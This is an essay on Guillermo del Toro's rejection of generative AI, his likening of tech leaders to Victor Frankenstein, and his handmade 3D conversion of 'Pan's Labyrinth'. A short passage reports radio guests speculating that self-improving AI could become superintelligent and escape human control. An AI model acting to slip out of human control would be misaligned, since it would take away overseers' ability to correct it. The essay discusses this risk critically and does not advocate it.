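# Guillermo del Toro's opposition to generative AI and his Frankenstein comparison

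## Del Toro, his film and his first statements on AI

Guillermo del Toro is a Mexican director, screenwriter and producer of fantasy and horror films, most of which portray the monster sympathetically. He won two Academy Awards for "The Shape of Water" (2017), in which a mute cleaner falls in love with an amphibious creature held captive in a US government laboratory, and a third for his animated "Pinocchio" (2022). In October 2025, while promoting his new film "Frankenstein", he told American public radio that he would rather die than use generative AI (Michigan Public, *Filmmaker Guillermo del Toro says 'I'd rather die' than use generative AI*, 2025). Generative AI is software, trained on existing works, that produces new text, images, video or sound on request. That autumn he also compared the arrogance of "tech bros", his informal name for the people who lead and promote technology companies,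 to that of Victor Frankenstein. By then he had been speaking against AI-made art for nearly three years, though not always so fiercely.

Del Toro grew up in Guadalajara and began making short films at about eight, with his father's Super 8 camera and a cast of toys. He later studied under the make-up artist Dick Smith and spent ten years designing effects make-up. His first attempt at a feature was a stop-motion film called "Omnivore". Vandals broke into the studio and destroyed the sets and about a hundred puppets, which had taken three years to make. He then turned to live action with "Cronos" (1993). He still prefers practical effects, which a crew makes physically with sets, models, puppets and make-up.

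Stop-motion is the extreme case of this. An animator moves a puppet slightly, photographs it, moves it again, and repeats this thousands of times. At the Annecy animation festival in 2023, del Toro called it the most intimate form of animation because of the bond between the animator and the physical model, Cartoon Brew reported. For "Pinocchio", which he directed with Mark Gustafson, the crew built one tree from materials including welded steel, aluminium wire, cardboard tube, shredded tulle, grapevine and hot glue. MoMA's *Guillermo del Toro*, a museum guide to the making of the film, lists these materials. In it, del Toro also says the question behind the story is whether something that was never alive can become human.

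Del Toro first saw the 1931 film of "Frankenstein", with Boris Karloff as the monster, as a child in Mexico. He told Michigan Public that the monster's entrance was "an epiphany", and he described it in terms from his Catholic upbringing: resurrection, ecstasy and stigmata. In Netflix's *Guillermo del Toro Explains His Adaptation of Frankenstein* (2025), he calls Mary Shelley's novel his Bible and the monster his "patron saint". So when he uses the story to criticise somebody, he compares them to Victor Frankenstein, the monster's maker.

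### Generative AI and CGI

An image generator is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Its developers train it on existing pictures and their captions, usually many millions of them from the web. In the most common method, they add random noise to each picture and adjust the values until the program becomes good at removing it. A user then types a description, which is called prompting, and the program starts with pure noise and removes it step by step until it has a picture that fits the description. The result is new in that it need not match any one picture in the training set, but the program learns only from other people's pictures and can imitate their style closely.

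The University of Sydney's *ChatGPT's Studio Ghibli-style images show its creative power* (2025) describes that imitation as both what attracts people and what they object to. It was published after OpenAI updated ChatGPT in March 2025 and users filled social media with family photographs redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company that Hayao Miyazaki co-founded. OpenAI told reporters that its system refused requests for the style of a living artist but allowed "broader studio styles", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). That distinction is hard to apply to Studio Ghibli because its style owes so much to Miyazaki, who is still alive.

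Computer-generated imagery (CGI) is decades older than generative AI. Artists build a figure as a three-dimensional model, give it a skeleton and a surface, place the lights, and decide how the figure moves, either pose by pose or by recording an actor. The computer then calculates the picture from those decisions. With generative AI, the user decides much less, and the software fills in the rest from patterns in its training material. The difference has narrowed somewhat, since newer generators accept reference images and detailed corrections.

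Del Toro's own films contain a good deal of CGI, and in *Guillermo del Toro Warns AI Is Leading Us Toward "Cinema Illiteracy"*, the film blogger Ruimy (2026) thought this raised questions about his stand. Using CGI would contradict that stand if he objected to computers as such, but he defended computer animation at the Toronto film festival in 2023. Film Stories' *Guillermo del Toro offers his take on artificial intelligence, animation* reports him saying that computer-animated figures too "have to be animated" and that the animator's personality passes into the model.

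### The novel and the film

Mary Shelley published "Frankenstein; or, The Modern Prometheus" in 1818. Victor Frankenstein, a student from Geneva, discovers how to give life to dead matter and assembles a large humanlike being from remains. When it opens its eyes, he is disgusted and runs away. The being has no name in the book and is usually called "the Creature". Strictly speaking, "Frankenstein" refers only to its maker. The Creature learns to speak and read by secretly watching a family in a cottage, who drive it out when they see it. It kills Victor's young brother, and a servant is hanged for the crime.

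The Creature then asks Victor to make it a female companion and promises that the two of them will go away and trouble nobody. Victor agrees and begins the work, but he grows afraid that the pair will breed and tears the unfinished companion apart. In revenge, the Creature kills Victor's closest friend and, on the wedding night, his bride. Victor pursues it into the Arctic and dies aboard a ship there. The Creature mourns over his body and leaves, promising to burn itself to death. Victor's experiment succeeds, which matters for the comparison with technology leaders. Most of the ruin follows because he then abandons the Creature and later breaks his promise to it.

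Del Toro had wanted to film Frankenstein since at least 2007, when he said he "would kill to make" a faithful version. Universal Pictures developed the project for a time but let it lapse, and Netflix revived it in 2023 with a budget of $120 million. Oscar Isaac plays Victor and Jacob Elordi plays the Creature. Filming ran from March to September 2024, mostly in Toronto. The film premiered at Venice on 30 August 2025, Mary Shelley's birthday. It opened in a limited number of US cinemas on 17 October and was released worldwide on Netflix on 7 November. Del Toro changed the story in several places, above all by letting Victor and the Creature make peace.

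The film had nine nominations at the Academy Awards of 15 March 2026, including best picture, and won three. Netflix lists the winners as Kate Hawley for costume design; Mike Hill, Jordan Samuel and Cliona Furey for make-up and hairstyling; and Tamara Deverell and Shane Vieau for production design. These departments make physical things for the camera, the part of film-making that del Toro most often praises.

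### The 2022 interview and Miyazaki's phrase

Del Toro's first widely reported statement on AI came before Netflix took up "Frankenstein". In December 2022, during publicity for "Pinocchio", the American entertainment site Decider asked him about the complaint that AI art steals from artists and cuts them out of the work. Three systems that generate pictures from written descriptions, DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, had reached the public that year. They made striking still images in seconds but often botched hands and lettering. AI video was still at the stage of laboratory demonstrations, which were silent and a few seconds long.

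The Mary Sue's *One of Film's Most Beloved Directors Says 'Real Art Is Made by Humans'* reprinted his answer at length. He said that art is an expression of the soul, and that he loves art made by humans and has no interest in illustrations that machines produce by extrapolating from information. He then passed on a remark by the illustrator Dave McKean, whose greatest hope was that AI "can interpolate information, but it cannot draw" and so would never catch a feeling or the softness of a face. Del Toro's own objection is about what he wants from art, so it would stand however much the software improved. McKean's is partly a prediction about what the software can do, which later systems could prove wrong.

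He mentioned Miyazaki only after this, and conditionally. He said that "if that conversation was being had about film, it would hurt deeply", and that he would then think it, as Miyazaki says, "an insult to life itself". Later reports dropped the condition. Scott wrote in *Guillermo del Toro Just Exposed the Biggest Problem With AI Movies* that in 2023 del Toro "called AI-assisted animation" an insult to life. The year is also wrong, since McGuire (2022) had covered the remark in *Guillermo del Toro Abhors AI Generated Art* on 17 December 2022.

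Miyazaki had been reacting to an experiment in AI animation, which was quite unlike an image generator. In a documentary that the Japanese broadcaster NHK showed on 13 November 2016, Nobuo Kawakami, the head of the technology company Dwango and a trainee producer at Studio Ghibli, showed him the work of Dwango's AI laboratory. As Loveridge (2016), in *Hayao Miyazaki Calls AI CG Animation Presentation 'An Insult to Life Itself'*, described it, a program had learned to move a human model forward, and faster, with no concept of pain. 404 Media's *Hayao Miyazaki, Who Said AI Is 'Insult to Life Itself'...* explains that this was an ordinary 3D model, with AI supplying the movements that would normally come from a human animator. The figure dragged itself along using its head as a foot. Kawakami suggested that such movement might suit a zombie game.

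*Hayao Miyazaki blasts animators on NHK over AI-generated 'zombie' clip*, in The Tokyo Reporter, gives the fullest account of the reply. Miyazaki spoke of a friend with a disability who struggles even to do a high-five, and said that whoever made the clip had probably given no thought to pain. He did not want to connect such a thing with his own work, and felt it was "some sort of insult toward life". He was therefore condemning the use of a broken body as a spectacle, and the attitude of the people who found it interesting. The demonstration did not involve copying artists' pictures.

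The link to present-day generators comes slightly later in the scene. Ghibli's producer Toshio Suzuki asked the team what they were aiming for, and one of them answered, "a machine that can draw pictures the same way a person does". The film then cuts to Miyazaki at his drawing board, saying that the end of the world feels near because people are losing confidence. The Mary Sue presented this as his answer to the programmers, but the cut does not establish that. Miyazaki had not rejected computers either, since he was then using CGI to make a short film, "Boro the Caterpillar". Del Toro's use of the phrase fairly reflects Miyazaki's general temper and his belief that animation begins in sympathy for a living body, but the quotation is weak evidence that Miyazaki had condemned generative AI in 2016.

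### Milder in 2023, dismissive in 2024

In 2023 del Toro sounded less troubled. At Annecy that June he told people to fear stupidity instead of AI, and added that he loved things that look handmade and hated perfection (Euronews, 2024). He repeated the joke in Toronto in September and added, "It's just a tool, right?" In the speech that Film Stories covered, he said that anyone who wanted films made by AI should have them at once, since he did not care about people who were content with something bad delivered quickly. He asked why they shouldn't just print out the Mona Lisa and say they made it. He seemed contemptuous of these people but showed little alarm about AI. At the same event, he argued that viewers can tell when a film hurt the person who made it, according to Rajput (2023) in *Guillermo del Toro on "autobiographical" art of Ghibli and Disney animation*.

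He developed that last idea in September 2024, near the end of shooting on "Frankenstein", in a talk at the British Film Institute (BFI) in London after a screening of "Pinocchio". He said AI had shown that it could do "semi-compelling screensavers" and essentially nothing else. He measured the value of art by "how much would you risk to be in its presence". He asked whether anyone would pay for those screensavers, or cry at them over a dead son or mother, or a misspent youth, and answered no with an obscenity.

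"Screensavers" was a rude but fairly accurate description of AI video at the time. OpenAI had shown Sora in February 2024, which made silent clips of up to a minute, but the public could not yet use it. The products people could use made clips of about ten seconds, which were often handsome but had little happening in them. The headline of The Playlist's *Guillermo Del Toro Says A.I. Can't Create Art...* turned his remarks into a general claim about art. In the passage the article quotes, he speaks of what AI "has demonstrated" and does not predict what it might do later. He gave no evidence for his view on whether AI-made work can move people.

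### The generators in late 2026

That description is now out of date. Seedance 2.5, launched in July 2026 by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, produces thirty seconds of video with sound in one pass, enough for a small story told across several shots. Users can extend a clip to several minutes and supply up to thirty reference images, according to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Google's November model makes shorter clips, of fifteen seconds, but lets users revise them in conversation. Some of its features are free to try, as Oberoi (2026) reported in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash...*. Still-image generation has advanced further. Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* (2026) lists one image model that works at up to 8K, sixteen times the pixels of a high-definition screen, and another that renders text well, which image models were notoriously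 bad at in 2022.

General-purpose AI agents can now also produce a short video from start to finish. One creator gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a single open-ended instruction, and it did the research, wrote the script, narrated it in a cloned voice and edited the video, according to DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026), a Chinese article on the video industry.

AI video models still make mistakes, especially in longer videos. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* tested four leading models in November 2026, after collecting complaints from people who use them for work. These users described a lead character whose face changes from one shot to the next, noodles that twist unnaturally, and shop signs in gibberish. Google researchers call the changing face "identity drift", and in September they presented a system meant to overcome it in Google Research's *Automating coherent long-form video generation*.

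People are now having this conversation about film, as del Toro said in 2022 they might one day. China's first fully AI-generated feature, "Sanxingdui: Future Memories", opened in cinemas on 23 October 2026 to weak ticket sales. It took longer to make than the quick product del Toro had mocked in Toronto. Nearly a hundred people spent more than two years on it, at a cost of over 10 million yuan ($1.5 million), according to The New Indian Express' *China's first AI film hits cinemas, but ticket sales lag* (2026). On 4 December, a Los Angeles cinema began showing "Gods Don't Give Gifts", a science fiction film by Zack London. About 31 people made it, and CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters...* reported that every image in it came from generative AI.

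## Comparing tech leaders to Victor Frankenstein

Del Toro gave two accounts of what AI had to do with "Frankenstein", and they seem to contradict each other when read separately. At the Venice film festival on 30 August 2025, he said the film was "not intended as a metaphor for that". On 23 October, he told the American public radio programme "Fresh Air" that he had wanted Victor's arrogance to resemble that of the tech bros.

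### What he said at Venice

In the rest of his answer at Venice, which was hardly about technology, del Toro said that the novel's main question is what makes us human, and that the film defends people's right to remain imperfect, according to The Independent's *Guillermo del Toro insists new Frankenstein film is not AI metaphor* (2025). He said he was not afraid of AI but of "natural stupidity", which, in Balmer's report for Reuters, he called "much more abundant". Balmer also wrote that del Toro had not been thinking about AI when he wrote the script. This paraphrase goes further than the quotation, since a writer can have a subject in mind without making the story a metaphor for it.

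Del Toro had already made the joke about stupidity at Annecy in 2023, where GeekTyrant's *Guillermo del Toro Weighs in On A.I* quotes him as adding, "Every intelligence is artificial. Stupidity is natural." He repeated it that summer at the Portland Art Museum, according to Far Out's *Guillermo del Toro is scared of "natural stupidity", not AI*, and was still using it at a dinner in 2026. The joke reflects his attitude fairly well, but we can learn little about this film from it because he was already using it before shooting began.

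### The "Fresh Air" interview

Terry Gross, the host of "Fresh Air", suggested to del Toro that the Creature is like AI because man creates it, it then lives on its own, and it can destroy man without quite understanding what it is doing. She asked what he thought about AI and whether it had informed the film "in any way". TechRepublic's *Filmmaker Guillermo del Toro Prefers Death to Using Generative AI* (2025) prints most of the exchange.

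Del Toro answered Gross, "It did and it didn't." He said it didn't, because his concern was natural stupidity. But he had wanted Victor's arrogance to be "similar in some ways to the tech bros", because Victor is "kind of blind, creating something without considering the consequences". Michigan Public's edited highlights leave out Gross's question and "It did and it didn't", so the comparison looks more central to the film than it did in the full conversation.

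The two statements fit together fairly well. If the film were a metaphor for AI, the Creature would presumably stand for AI. Del Toro rejected that metaphor at Venice and did not take up Gross's version of it. In October he granted only a partial likeness between Victor's arrogance and that of tech bros. He may not have been thinking of AI in particular, since people were using the term "tech bros" for social media and cryptocurrency entrepreneurs well before ChatGPT. He was also already blaming powerful men at Venice. In Atmos' *'Frankenstein' Puts the Human Cost of Mastery Over Nature on Full Display*, Jacob Elordi recalls him saying there that the real monsters of the world are "the men in suits".

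Balmer's paraphrase is harder to reconcile with "I did want", which describes an intention. Del Toro may have added the likeness after writing the script, while he was directing Oscar Isaac, or he may have wanted to keep a question about AI from taking over the film's premiere. The two remarks are not enough to tell which explanation, if either, is right.

Del Toro did not name any tech bros in his answer. TechRepublic added the names of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta. WBUR's *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?*, an episode of the radio programme "On Point" broadcast on 31 October 2025, played his remark and then recordings of the same two men. Other outlets altered what he had said. Tangermann, in *Guillermo del Toro on Using AI*, wrote that del Toro said the tech sector's hubris had inspired the film. The magazine ¡Hola! reported him as saying that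 the tech bros "create because they can", "not because they should". Those words more closely resemble dialogue from "Jurassic Park" and do not appear in his answer to Gross.

### Children, "ones and zeros" and "I'd rather die"

Right after the comparison, del Toro said that "we have to take a pause and consider where we're going". He did not say who should pause or for how long, and he then turned to bringing up children, so he was probably not calling for a halt to AI development. In the recording that WBUR played, he said that no generation in history had been raised right all over the world, and that this was in a way our biggest failure. He seems to have meant that people are working hard to teach machines to think when they have never learned to raise children well.

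That is close to the subject of del Toro's film. In Netflix Tudum's *'Frankenstein' Ending Explained*, he says he built it around fathers and sons, and around how a son takes on the role of a father. Victor's father, a surgeon, teaches him medicine with much cruelty and corporal punishment, and Victor later treats the Creature with the same cruelty.

Del Toro went on to say that "ones and zeros" give you the information but not "the alchemy of emotion, spirituality, and feeling". This is a weak argument about computers, because they also store recorded music and, on Netflix, "Frankenstein" itself as ones and zeros, and both can move people. He had a better point when he mentioned "experience" just before, since a language model has processed a great deal of writing about grief without having lost anyone. He did not discuss whether someone must have felt an emotion to make work that arouses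 it in others.

He then conceded, "I'm not saying it's impossible to replicate," but argued that we already have emotion and feeling "readily available" in the next generation of children. The clip WBUR played ended before this, so its listeners heard a more absolute claim about what machines lack. In full, the remark is mostly about priorities. It is also more cautious than Dave McKean's statement that AI "cannot draw", which del Toro had shared approvingly in 2022.

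Del Toro told Gross that he was 61 and hoped to remain uninterested in using AI "until I croak". Somebody had recently emailed to ask for his stance on AI, he said, and his whole reply was "I'd rather die". That reply was about his own work and didn't include a rule for other film-makers.

### Victor, Harlander and the Creature

The film's Victor is easy to see as a technology founder because he is a gifted man who stages a striking demonstration and despises the institution that judges him. In Edinburgh, he shows an audience how his experiment will work by tossing a ball to what looks like a statue, which catches it. London Review of Books' *At the Movies* attributes his expulsion from the Royal College of Medicine more to his conviction that "God is inept" than to his science. Later he slips into the priest's side of a confessional to listen to Elizabeth, his brother's fiancée, and learns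 that her chief sin is hating him and his arrogance.

Del Toro invented the character Heinrich Harlander (Christoph Waltz), an arms manufacturer who pays for Victor's laboratory in an abandoned water tower and fills it with the latest equipment. Michelle Santiago Cortés, in ArtReview's *Guillermo del Toro's Technological Sublime*, points out that del Toro moved the story forward to the Crimean War of the 1850s, a conflict known for its new technology. Victor takes his materials from hanged criminals and the war dead. Harlander follows him with a camera that uses a photographic process only a few years old. He also owns a rare anatomical specimen of the lymphatic system, which proves vital to the project and which nobody else can study because it is in his private collection.

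In return, Harlander wants immortality and hopes to have his mind transferred to a new body. Scott Collura, a film writer who appeared on "On Point", called him essentially a venture capitalist. Public Books' *Victor Frankenstein, ABD* calls Harlander an "angel investor" and says it is hard to imagine that del Toro did not have certain tech billionaires in mind. The essay cites investor Peter Thiel's talk of transforming the human body into an immortal one and Altman's early support for Nectome, a start-up that hoped to back up people's minds.

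In some respects Harlander suits the comparison better than Victor does, although del Toro did not mention him to Gross. Harlander funds Victor's work and expects something for his money, an arrangement that is absent from Shelley's novel and much closer to how an AI company works. But war profiteers and rich men afraid of dying existed before Silicon Valley, so the character does not prove what del Toro intended.

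Del Toro did not say what the Creature would correspond to in his comparison. He told Gross that he wanted it to look "newly minted", like an anatomical chart when it is first born, and like the life-size figures of Jesus in the churches of his childhood. None of this suggests a machine. A Public Books essay nevertheless argues that the Creature is by definition an artificial intelligence. In the novel it learns from overheard conversations and books, with hardly anyone to correct it, much as a language model learns from text. In the film an old man in a cottage also gives it some encouragement, which the essay credits for making it much less vicious than in the novel.

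Equating the monster with AI, as Gross does, would work against del Toro. The monster is his "patron saint" and the injured party in his film, so if it stood for AI, he would be asking audiences to pity the software. He compares only the makers, Victor and the tech leaders. Bohemian's *Frankenstein's Miss, Guillermo del Toro Blew His Chance* expresses disappointment with this approach, arguing that a story about human-created intelligence has to be about AI at this moment and that del Toro neglected the power of technology companies. By contrast, Engadget's review is headlined *Guillermo del Toro delivers a Frankenstein for the tech bro era*. The film works without the comparison, though viewers who already have it in mind will find support for it.

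Del Toro could also have told Gross that Victor builds the Creature out of people who never agreed to it, much as developers train image generators on pictures by artists who mostly never agreed, but he didn't. This parallel would have tied Victor to his objections to AI art. The comparison he did make concerns only the character of the people in charge.

### Eileen Hunt's correction

Eileen Hunt, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame and the author of "Artificial Life After Frankenstein", called del Toro one of this century's most important scholars of the novel on "On Point", but disagreed with him about stupidity. She said Shelley was concerned less with stupidity as part of human nature than with "moral stupidity", which Hunt defined as doing the wrong thing when we could use our minds to do the right one. In her account, people make this stupidity, just as they make intelligence.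 Hunt had not yet seen the film, so she based her argument on the book.

The distinction determines how much blame the tech bros deserve. People can be blamed for arrogance but not for being born stupid, so del Toro's comparison works better with Hunt's kind of stupidity than with his own. Del Toro's remark about badly raised children also fits Hunt's kind better, because it treats human failings as a product of upbringing.

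By Hunt's account of the plot, the word "blind" is also only partly accurate. It describes Victor when he makes the Creature, but not when he starts making the companion and thinks about what might follow. In the novel, he reflects that she may be far more malignant than her mate, that she has made no promise to leave people alone, and that the pair may have children who threaten the whole human race. Hunt compared this to the thought experiment about superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made familiar, in which machines grow so capable that people lose control of them. The comparison is loose, because Victor fears that the pair will breed, while Bostrom worries about runaway intelligence. But both try to work out beforehand whether the creation could be stopped.

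Hunt called it tyrannical of Victor to destroy the companion in front of the Creature, even if he acted with foresight and good intentions. Del Toro's film drops this episode. As Public Books notes, its Victor refuses outright to make a companion. Del Toro's description therefore fits his own Victor better than Shelley's.

The other guests on the programme found different warnings in the story. Christopher DiCarlo, a philosopher who works on AI risk, said "perhaps" when asked whether AI is a modern Frankenstein's monster. He feared that companies would let their systems improve themselves until they became superintelligent, at which point "we don't know what it's going to think of us". Like Gross, he compared AI to the Creature. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson was more concerned about the wish to make a perfect imitation of a human being, which he thought was as seductive now as it was for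 Victor. He would prefer tools that help people do new things, because imitations take power away from workers and concentrate wealth. His warning applies most directly to artists, though he was talking about labour in general.

In ArtReview, Santiago Cortés wondered whether Shelley was already criticising "the tech bros specifically". Like del Toro, she blames the people who built AI, and she concluded that AI itself has never been the issue. But she gives del Toro little credit for the comparison, because every century has its arrogant tech bros and profiteers. Earlier uses of the story support her point. Hunt mentioned that newspapers were using Frankenstein as a metaphor for Charles Babbage's calculating machines by the 1830s, and guests on Science Friday had applied the story to Silicon Valley start-ups before del Toro did. Because the comparison fits so many inventors, it cannot show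 what is peculiar to AI. Her conclusion also doesn't quite match del Toro's position, since he told Gross that he would never be interested in generative AI, whoever built it.

### Making the Creature or abandoning it

Del Toro's phrase about "creating something without considering the consequences" doesn't specify what Victor did wrong. One reading is that he should never have made the Creature, or not so soon. By that reading, AI companies should hold back any system whose effects they cannot foresee. DiCarlo made a similar argument. He said that when he wanted to build such a machine in the 1990s, he planned to keep it off the internet, whereas companies now routinely connect their models to it. He also drafted an international accord, he said, so that safeguards would be in place before anyone turned on "that final switch".

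The other answer is that the experiment succeeded and Victor's fault was running away from it. The novel's plot supports this better, as do several responses to the film. Engadget's reviewer wrote that Victor "didn't consider what he owed to the new life form". Washington Examiner's *Guillermo del Toro's Frankenstein* calls the question of playing God fairly uninteresting compared with what we owe the beings we create. Every's *Frankenstein is not your AI metaphor at least not like that* argues that Victor's mistake was treating a public act as a private science project, and that the person to fear is the one who "shrugs and ships anyway". On this view, a company may build AI, but it must keep watching for harm, repair what it can and take responsibility for the rest.

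Hunt took the second answer furthest. She reads the novel as a study of child abuse, in which neglect turns a harmless being violent, and she thinks we would owe artificially intelligent beings a humane upbringing if we came to see them as our children. She cited Alan Turing's 1948 suggestion that people might train a machine as they train a child. Her argument assumes that neglect could matter to an AI, and researchers disagree about whether any current system has experiences. In his own remark about children, by contrast, del Toro wanted people to attend to the ones they already have.

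"Abandonment" is an awkward word for most AI companies, because they keep their models on their own servers, revise them and charge for access. A company comes closest to Victor's flight when it releases a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, for anyone to download, because the developer cannot then recall it. The novel leaves open how much blame the Creature deserves, as a review from Word on Fire observes. Del Toro does not treat AI as a character, so his comparison leaves all the blame with the makers.

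### Whether "blind" is fair

Del Toro did not name anyone, so his description can only be compared with likely candidates, and it fits some better than others. In the recording that WBUR played, Zuckerberg looked forward to a world of abundance that would also be "a lot funnier", and the programme's presenter complained that some technology leaders were unreflectively optimistic.

The description fits Altman poorly, and also Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic. In May 2023 both signed a public statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In testimony to the US Senate that month, Altman proposed that a government agency license the most capable models. Amodei testified in July, warning that AI might help people make biological weapons within a few years and asking that new models be required to pass safety tests before release.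 Their companies have since released much stronger models.

These men have clearly considered the consequences, at least the catastrophic ones. They have said less about those that trouble del Toro most, such as what happens to art when people stop making it by hand. If they are at fault, Hunt's "moral stupidity" describes them better than blindness does, because it applies to people who can see the danger and carry on. They would defend carrying on by saying that it is better for careful companies to lead than careless ones. That argument may be sound, but it depends on great confidence in their own carefulness, which makes arrogance the harder charge for them to answer.

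The comparison also leaves out competition. Victor has no rivals and could stop whenever he liked. DiCarlo recalled that Elon Musk had said nobody should be building this technology, then started building it himself because the others would not stop. If one company stops, its competitors can continue without it, which is a good reason to ask for rules that bind everyone but also gives each company an excuse to keep going until those rules exist.

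## Defending handmade images: the case of "Pan's Labyrinth"

Del Toro gave his fullest argument against using AI in art in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, which Cartoon Brew's *Guillermo Del Toro On What Artists Lose To AI* reported in September 2026. His earlier "screensavers" remark was about what the software produced, but on Reddit he described what artists lose by using it. His main example was the Pale Man, a monster from "Pan's Labyrinth" (2006).

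The film is set in Spain in 1944, where a captain in Franco's army is hunting down the last rebels. His stepdaughter, Ofelia, meets a faun who sets her three tasks. One of them takes her to the Pale Man, a monster who eats children. He has sagging white skin and no eyes, and sits motionless in front of a banquet. When Ofelia steals some food, he wakes, pushes a pair of eyeballs into the palms of his hands and holds them up to look for her.

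### How the Pale Man lost his face

Del Toro and his crew first sculpted the Pale Man as an old man with a face. Then del Toro saw a photograph of a manta ray and, within the same week or month, the poster for Don Coscarelli's horror film "Phantasm". Together they led him to say, "Take out the face," and he then decided to put the eyes in the hands. He said this was possible because he had lived with the idea of the creature for a month or two.

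BFI's *Guillermo del Toro's advice for young filmmakers* describes a class in which he gave another source for the eyes. He traced them to his Catholic upbringing and to stigmata, the wounds of Christ that appear on the hands of saints. This is compatible with his Reddit account, which credited the ray and the poster only with the missing face.

From this example he argued that most of the work on an image happens before there is anything to show, and that this work gives an artist ideas nobody would have without it. He said AI "can get you to the middle really fast", but reaching "that top 10%" takes a long exchange between artist and work. He also said that AI only rearranges what people have already done, whereas creation means making something that has never been done. He added that artists who rely on AI lose their apprenticeship, even if they are established, because "you're never a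 master".

### "Alchemy" and permutation

If creation requires making something nobody has made before, the Pale Man only partly qualifies. Del Toro based him on an old man, a fish, a film poster and a religious image. In 1776, the Japanese artist Toriyama Sekien had already published a picture of Tenome, a ghostly blind man who, like the Pale Man, has an eye in each hand, though del Toro may never have seen it.

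Del Toro answered that the ray and the poster were not permutations in an equation: "They are alchemy." The word explains little by itself, but his story includes two things that a list of sources would miss. He took away the most expressive part of a finished sculpture, and he said elsewhere in the session that designing a creature often depends on what you remove. He also recognised that a monster who has to pick up his eyes before he can look at anything belonged in a story about obedience under a dictatorship. Recognising that is harder than combining an old man with a manta ray or asking an image generator to draw eyes in a pair of palms.

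So "alchemy" is best understood as judgement about which of many possible combinations to keep. That takes skill, but it doesn't separate sculptors from people who use a generator, who also have to choose.

The remark about permutations is also hard to defend as a general claim about AI, because in 2026 AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Every proof is in a sense a rearrangement, since each step follows from accepted rules. But nobody had found these proofs before, so a permutation can be new.

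AI's success in mathematics does not show that it can succeed in art. A computer can check whether each step of a proof is valid without relying on anyone's taste, but no such check exists for a monster design. If software generated ten thousand versions of the Pale Man, the only available way to tell that the faceless one was best would be to see how people respond to it.

### Spending months with a generator

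An artist could also prompt slowly. She could generate a hundred images of old men, pin them to a wall, see a photograph of a manta ray three weeks later and ask for the face to be removed. "Sanxingdui: Future Memories", China's AI-generated feature, took more than two years to make. Del Toro's point about time is therefore about habits. A clay head takes days to make, which gives the sculptor time to become dissatisfied with it. A generator takes seconds to produce something that looks finished, which makes it tempting to stop.

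One experiment gives this some support. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, gave 60 people a visual design task. Those who had an image generator stuck more closely to the example they had seen at the start, and came up with fewer, less varied and less original ideas than people working without help. This is close to what del Toro means by "the middle". But the participants worked for only one short session, so the experiment can't show what happens to a professional who keeps a generator at hand for two months.

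Del Toro's argument about accidents is weaker. He said that about 30% of a great image comes about by accident, such as a drop of water hitting the lens, and he praised Christopher Nolan for putting Matt Damon in a real storm at sea for "The Odyssey". But he also recalled James Cameron showing him flares of light in a shot from "Terminator 2". Cameron's team had added them on purpose, because an audience will believe an image if it contains an accident, and the fake accident worked. Del Toro does say that the best accidents are the ones nobody tries to cause, but image generators produce plenty of those too, since they start from random noise, though theirs can't be caused by physical events such as a storm at sea.

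### Converting the film by hand

While making these arguments, del Toro was having "Pan's Labyrinth" converted to 3D for its twentieth anniversary. At the San Diego Comic-Con in July 2026, he said that he and the distributor, Cineverse, were paying for the conversion themselves and would use "absolutely no goddamn AI", according to *Guillermo del Toro Is Converting 'Pan's Labyrinth' to 3D Without AI* (Lussier, 2026). He said he didn't care that this would cost much more. The film returned to American cinemas that October.

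A 3D film needs two slightly different pictures for every frame, one for each eye, and a film shot with an ordinary camera has only one. To make the other, artists trace the outline of each person and object, a step called rotoscoping. They then decide how near or far each one should appear, and a computer shifts the shapes sideways to match. This opens gaps where the background was hidden, which artists paint in. "Pan's Labyrinth" runs about two hours, or roughly 170,000 frames. Cameron had told del Toro to spend at least 300 days on the conversion.

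In July, del Toro said about 1,000 people were rotoscoping the film. By its release he said more than 1,300 had worked on it, though he did not want to give an exact number. Squires (2026), in *Over 1,000 Human Artists Turned 'Pan's Labyrinth' into a Brand New 3D*, changed "people" to "human artists". The article is partly publicity, since it appeared on Bloody Disgusting, a horror site that Cineverse owns. Several outlets also applied the rule too broadly. Euronews extended it to the whole restoration, but in Lussier's fuller account del Toro was talking about the 3D conversion. He was happy to say that the tools for the new colour grade had improved since 2006.

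"A human makes the decision of depth," del Toro told the Comic-Con audience. In this film the decision is artistic, because he wanted Ofelia's real world to look rather flat and the fantasy world very deep. lytrules (2026) saw two finished scenes at a party there and reports in *Comic-Con 2026* that the Pale Man's chamber now stretched far back into the frame. The subtitles worked less well, and some seemed to be embedded in the faun's body.

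But people could decide the depth of everything and leave the tracing to software. A program that finds the edge of an actor's sleeve does not invent pictures, and using one would not have stopped del Toro from thinking of anything, since he finished designing the film twenty years ago. The Pale Man argument gives him little reason to ban AI from this job, so his reason has to be the one about apprenticeship.

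### Apprenticeship and the "lineage of art"

Del Toro said at Comic-Con that "it's not about who gets the job". He said he was protecting a lineage of art, and argued that a generation that never learns its craft loses the rest of the medium's history. Fedak reported much the same words in *Guillermo del Toro said 'Absolutely No Goddamn AI' in 'Pan's Labyrinth'*. Del Toro is right that a craft could disappear even if every artist found well-paid work elsewhere. But protecting the lineage also requires protecting jobs, because people learn most film crafts by being paid to do the simpler parts of them. Rotoscoping, for example, has long been a common first job in visual effects.

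Del Toro's own training only partly fits the argument. He learned make-up effects through a three-year correspondence course run by Dick Smith, according to Joe Fordham's profile of del Toro in American Cinematographer (2026). Nobody in Mexico sold the materials, so he had to find local equivalents himself. AI does not prevent a determined teenager from doing that today, and a chatbot might help. However, he also learned from the director Jaime Humberto Hermosillo, who let everybody in his circle work on his films, and del Toro produced one of them at 19. Beginners can learn that way only if there is work for them to do.

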